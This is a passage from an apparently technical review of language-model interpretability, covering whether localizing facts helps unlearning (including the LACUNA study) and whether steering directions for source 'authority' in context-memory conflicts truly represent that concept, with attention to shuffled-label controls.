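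Knowing the true location made no clear difference. Across two models, four unlearning methods and two measures of the balance between forgetting and keeping other knowledge, every p-value was above 0.3. With one method in Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.619 for the true location and 0.625 for the random one. Lee and colleagues also trained each set of vectors to reproduce the MLP outputs of a model that had never seen the facts, and the random set did this about as well as the true one. So other weights can compensate inside the network as well as at its output.

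Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, reached a more favourable conclusion about location. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, restricting the updates to chosen weights scattered through most of the network. They then scored how well each unlearning method targeted the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a simple method given the true location scored 0.915.

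Boglioni and colleagues then trained the models on other personal details and counted how many of the forgotten people's email addresses reappeared. The fewest reappeared with the method that used the true location. But for phone numbers and driver's licences, that method did no better than the best existing one.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Lee and colleagues did not try to recover the removed facts. Changing the weights in either of two regions could suppress an answer equally well, even if only one of the changes erases the fact. But the main comparison in *LACUNA* is between different unlearning algorithms, so some of the advantage may come from the algorithm. Running the same algorithm on an equal number of randomly chosen weights, as Lee and colleagues did, would isolate the effect of location. Both studies also artificially confined the facts to part of the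 model, whereas ordinary training may spread a fact much more widely.

How a model represents a fact may matter as well as where the fact is stored. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and unlearning algorithms fixed. During unlearning, models whose representations of different information overlapped less lost less of the knowledge they were meant to keep.

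### Changing an answer without representing a concept

A state that changes the answer may not represent the concept the researcher has in mind. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested this with prompts that contradict what a model learned in training. One prompt says the grass is "definitely purple", and another describes the same claim as an unverified rumour. Models follow the confident version more often. Shih and colleagues asked whether a direction in the hidden states carries this effect of authority.

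They estimated the direction s from prompts where the context agreed with the model's knowledge, by subtracting the average low-authority state from the average high-authority one. On the conflicting prompts, they then swapped only the part of the state that lies along s:

h′_low = h_low + (z_high − z_low)s

Here z is the state's coordinate along s. They made this swap at eight layers, and also made the reverse swap into the high-authority prompt. If low authority is the reference input, the first swap measures Pearl's natural indirect effect and the reverse swap measures the total indirect effect.

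Shih and colleagues report that the swaps closed 68% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B, while random directions had almost no effect. These percentages add the effects of both swaps and divide by a single gap, so a complete transfer would be 200%. The average swap in Qwen transferred about a third of the effect of authority. That was about seven times as much as the best control direction, although the margins in Llama and OLMo were smaller.

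The researchers then added more directions, taken from differences between high- and low-authority prompts in cases of conflict. They fitted the directions on 36 subjects, such as grass, and tested them on 24 new ones in Qwen. The average swap carried 33% of the effect with one direction, 69% with two, and 84% with four. The added directions clearly influence the answer, even for facts that the researchers didn't use to choose them.

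The controls don't support the conclusion that authority occupies several directions. Shih and colleagues repeated the procedure 99 times with shuffled authority labels. With two directions, all 99 shuffled versions did at least as well as the real one, and with four directions, 66 did. The real second direction was also not distinguishable from random mixtures of the added directions.

A likely reason is that the swapped values still came from real high- and low-authority prompts. These prompts lead to different answers, so values along many directions will differ in ways that affect the answer, whether or not those differences concern authority. The shuffled directions may also have captured part of the authority signal by chance. The controls therefore show that the added directions' effect on the answer is not evidence that they represent authority, without proving that the directions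 are unrelated to it.

A direction can also distinguish two conditions accurately even when intervening on it at a single layer has little effect. An authority direction that Shih and colleagues derived from questions about states distinguished high from low authority almost perfectly on questions about countries, and vice versa. Yet swapping values along it at any single layer changed the model's choices by at most 4 percentage points. They did not try swapping at several layers together in this setting, although doing so had produced the larger effects on questions about colour.

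Claims about stored facts need similar controls. An MLP output that makes "Seattle" more likely in a prompt about the Space Needle may carry only the information that the subject is an American landmark. A researcher could check by inserting the same MLP's output from a prompt about a landmark in Chicago. If "Seattle" became just as likely, the original output would not be specific to the Space Needle's location, however large its indirect effect.
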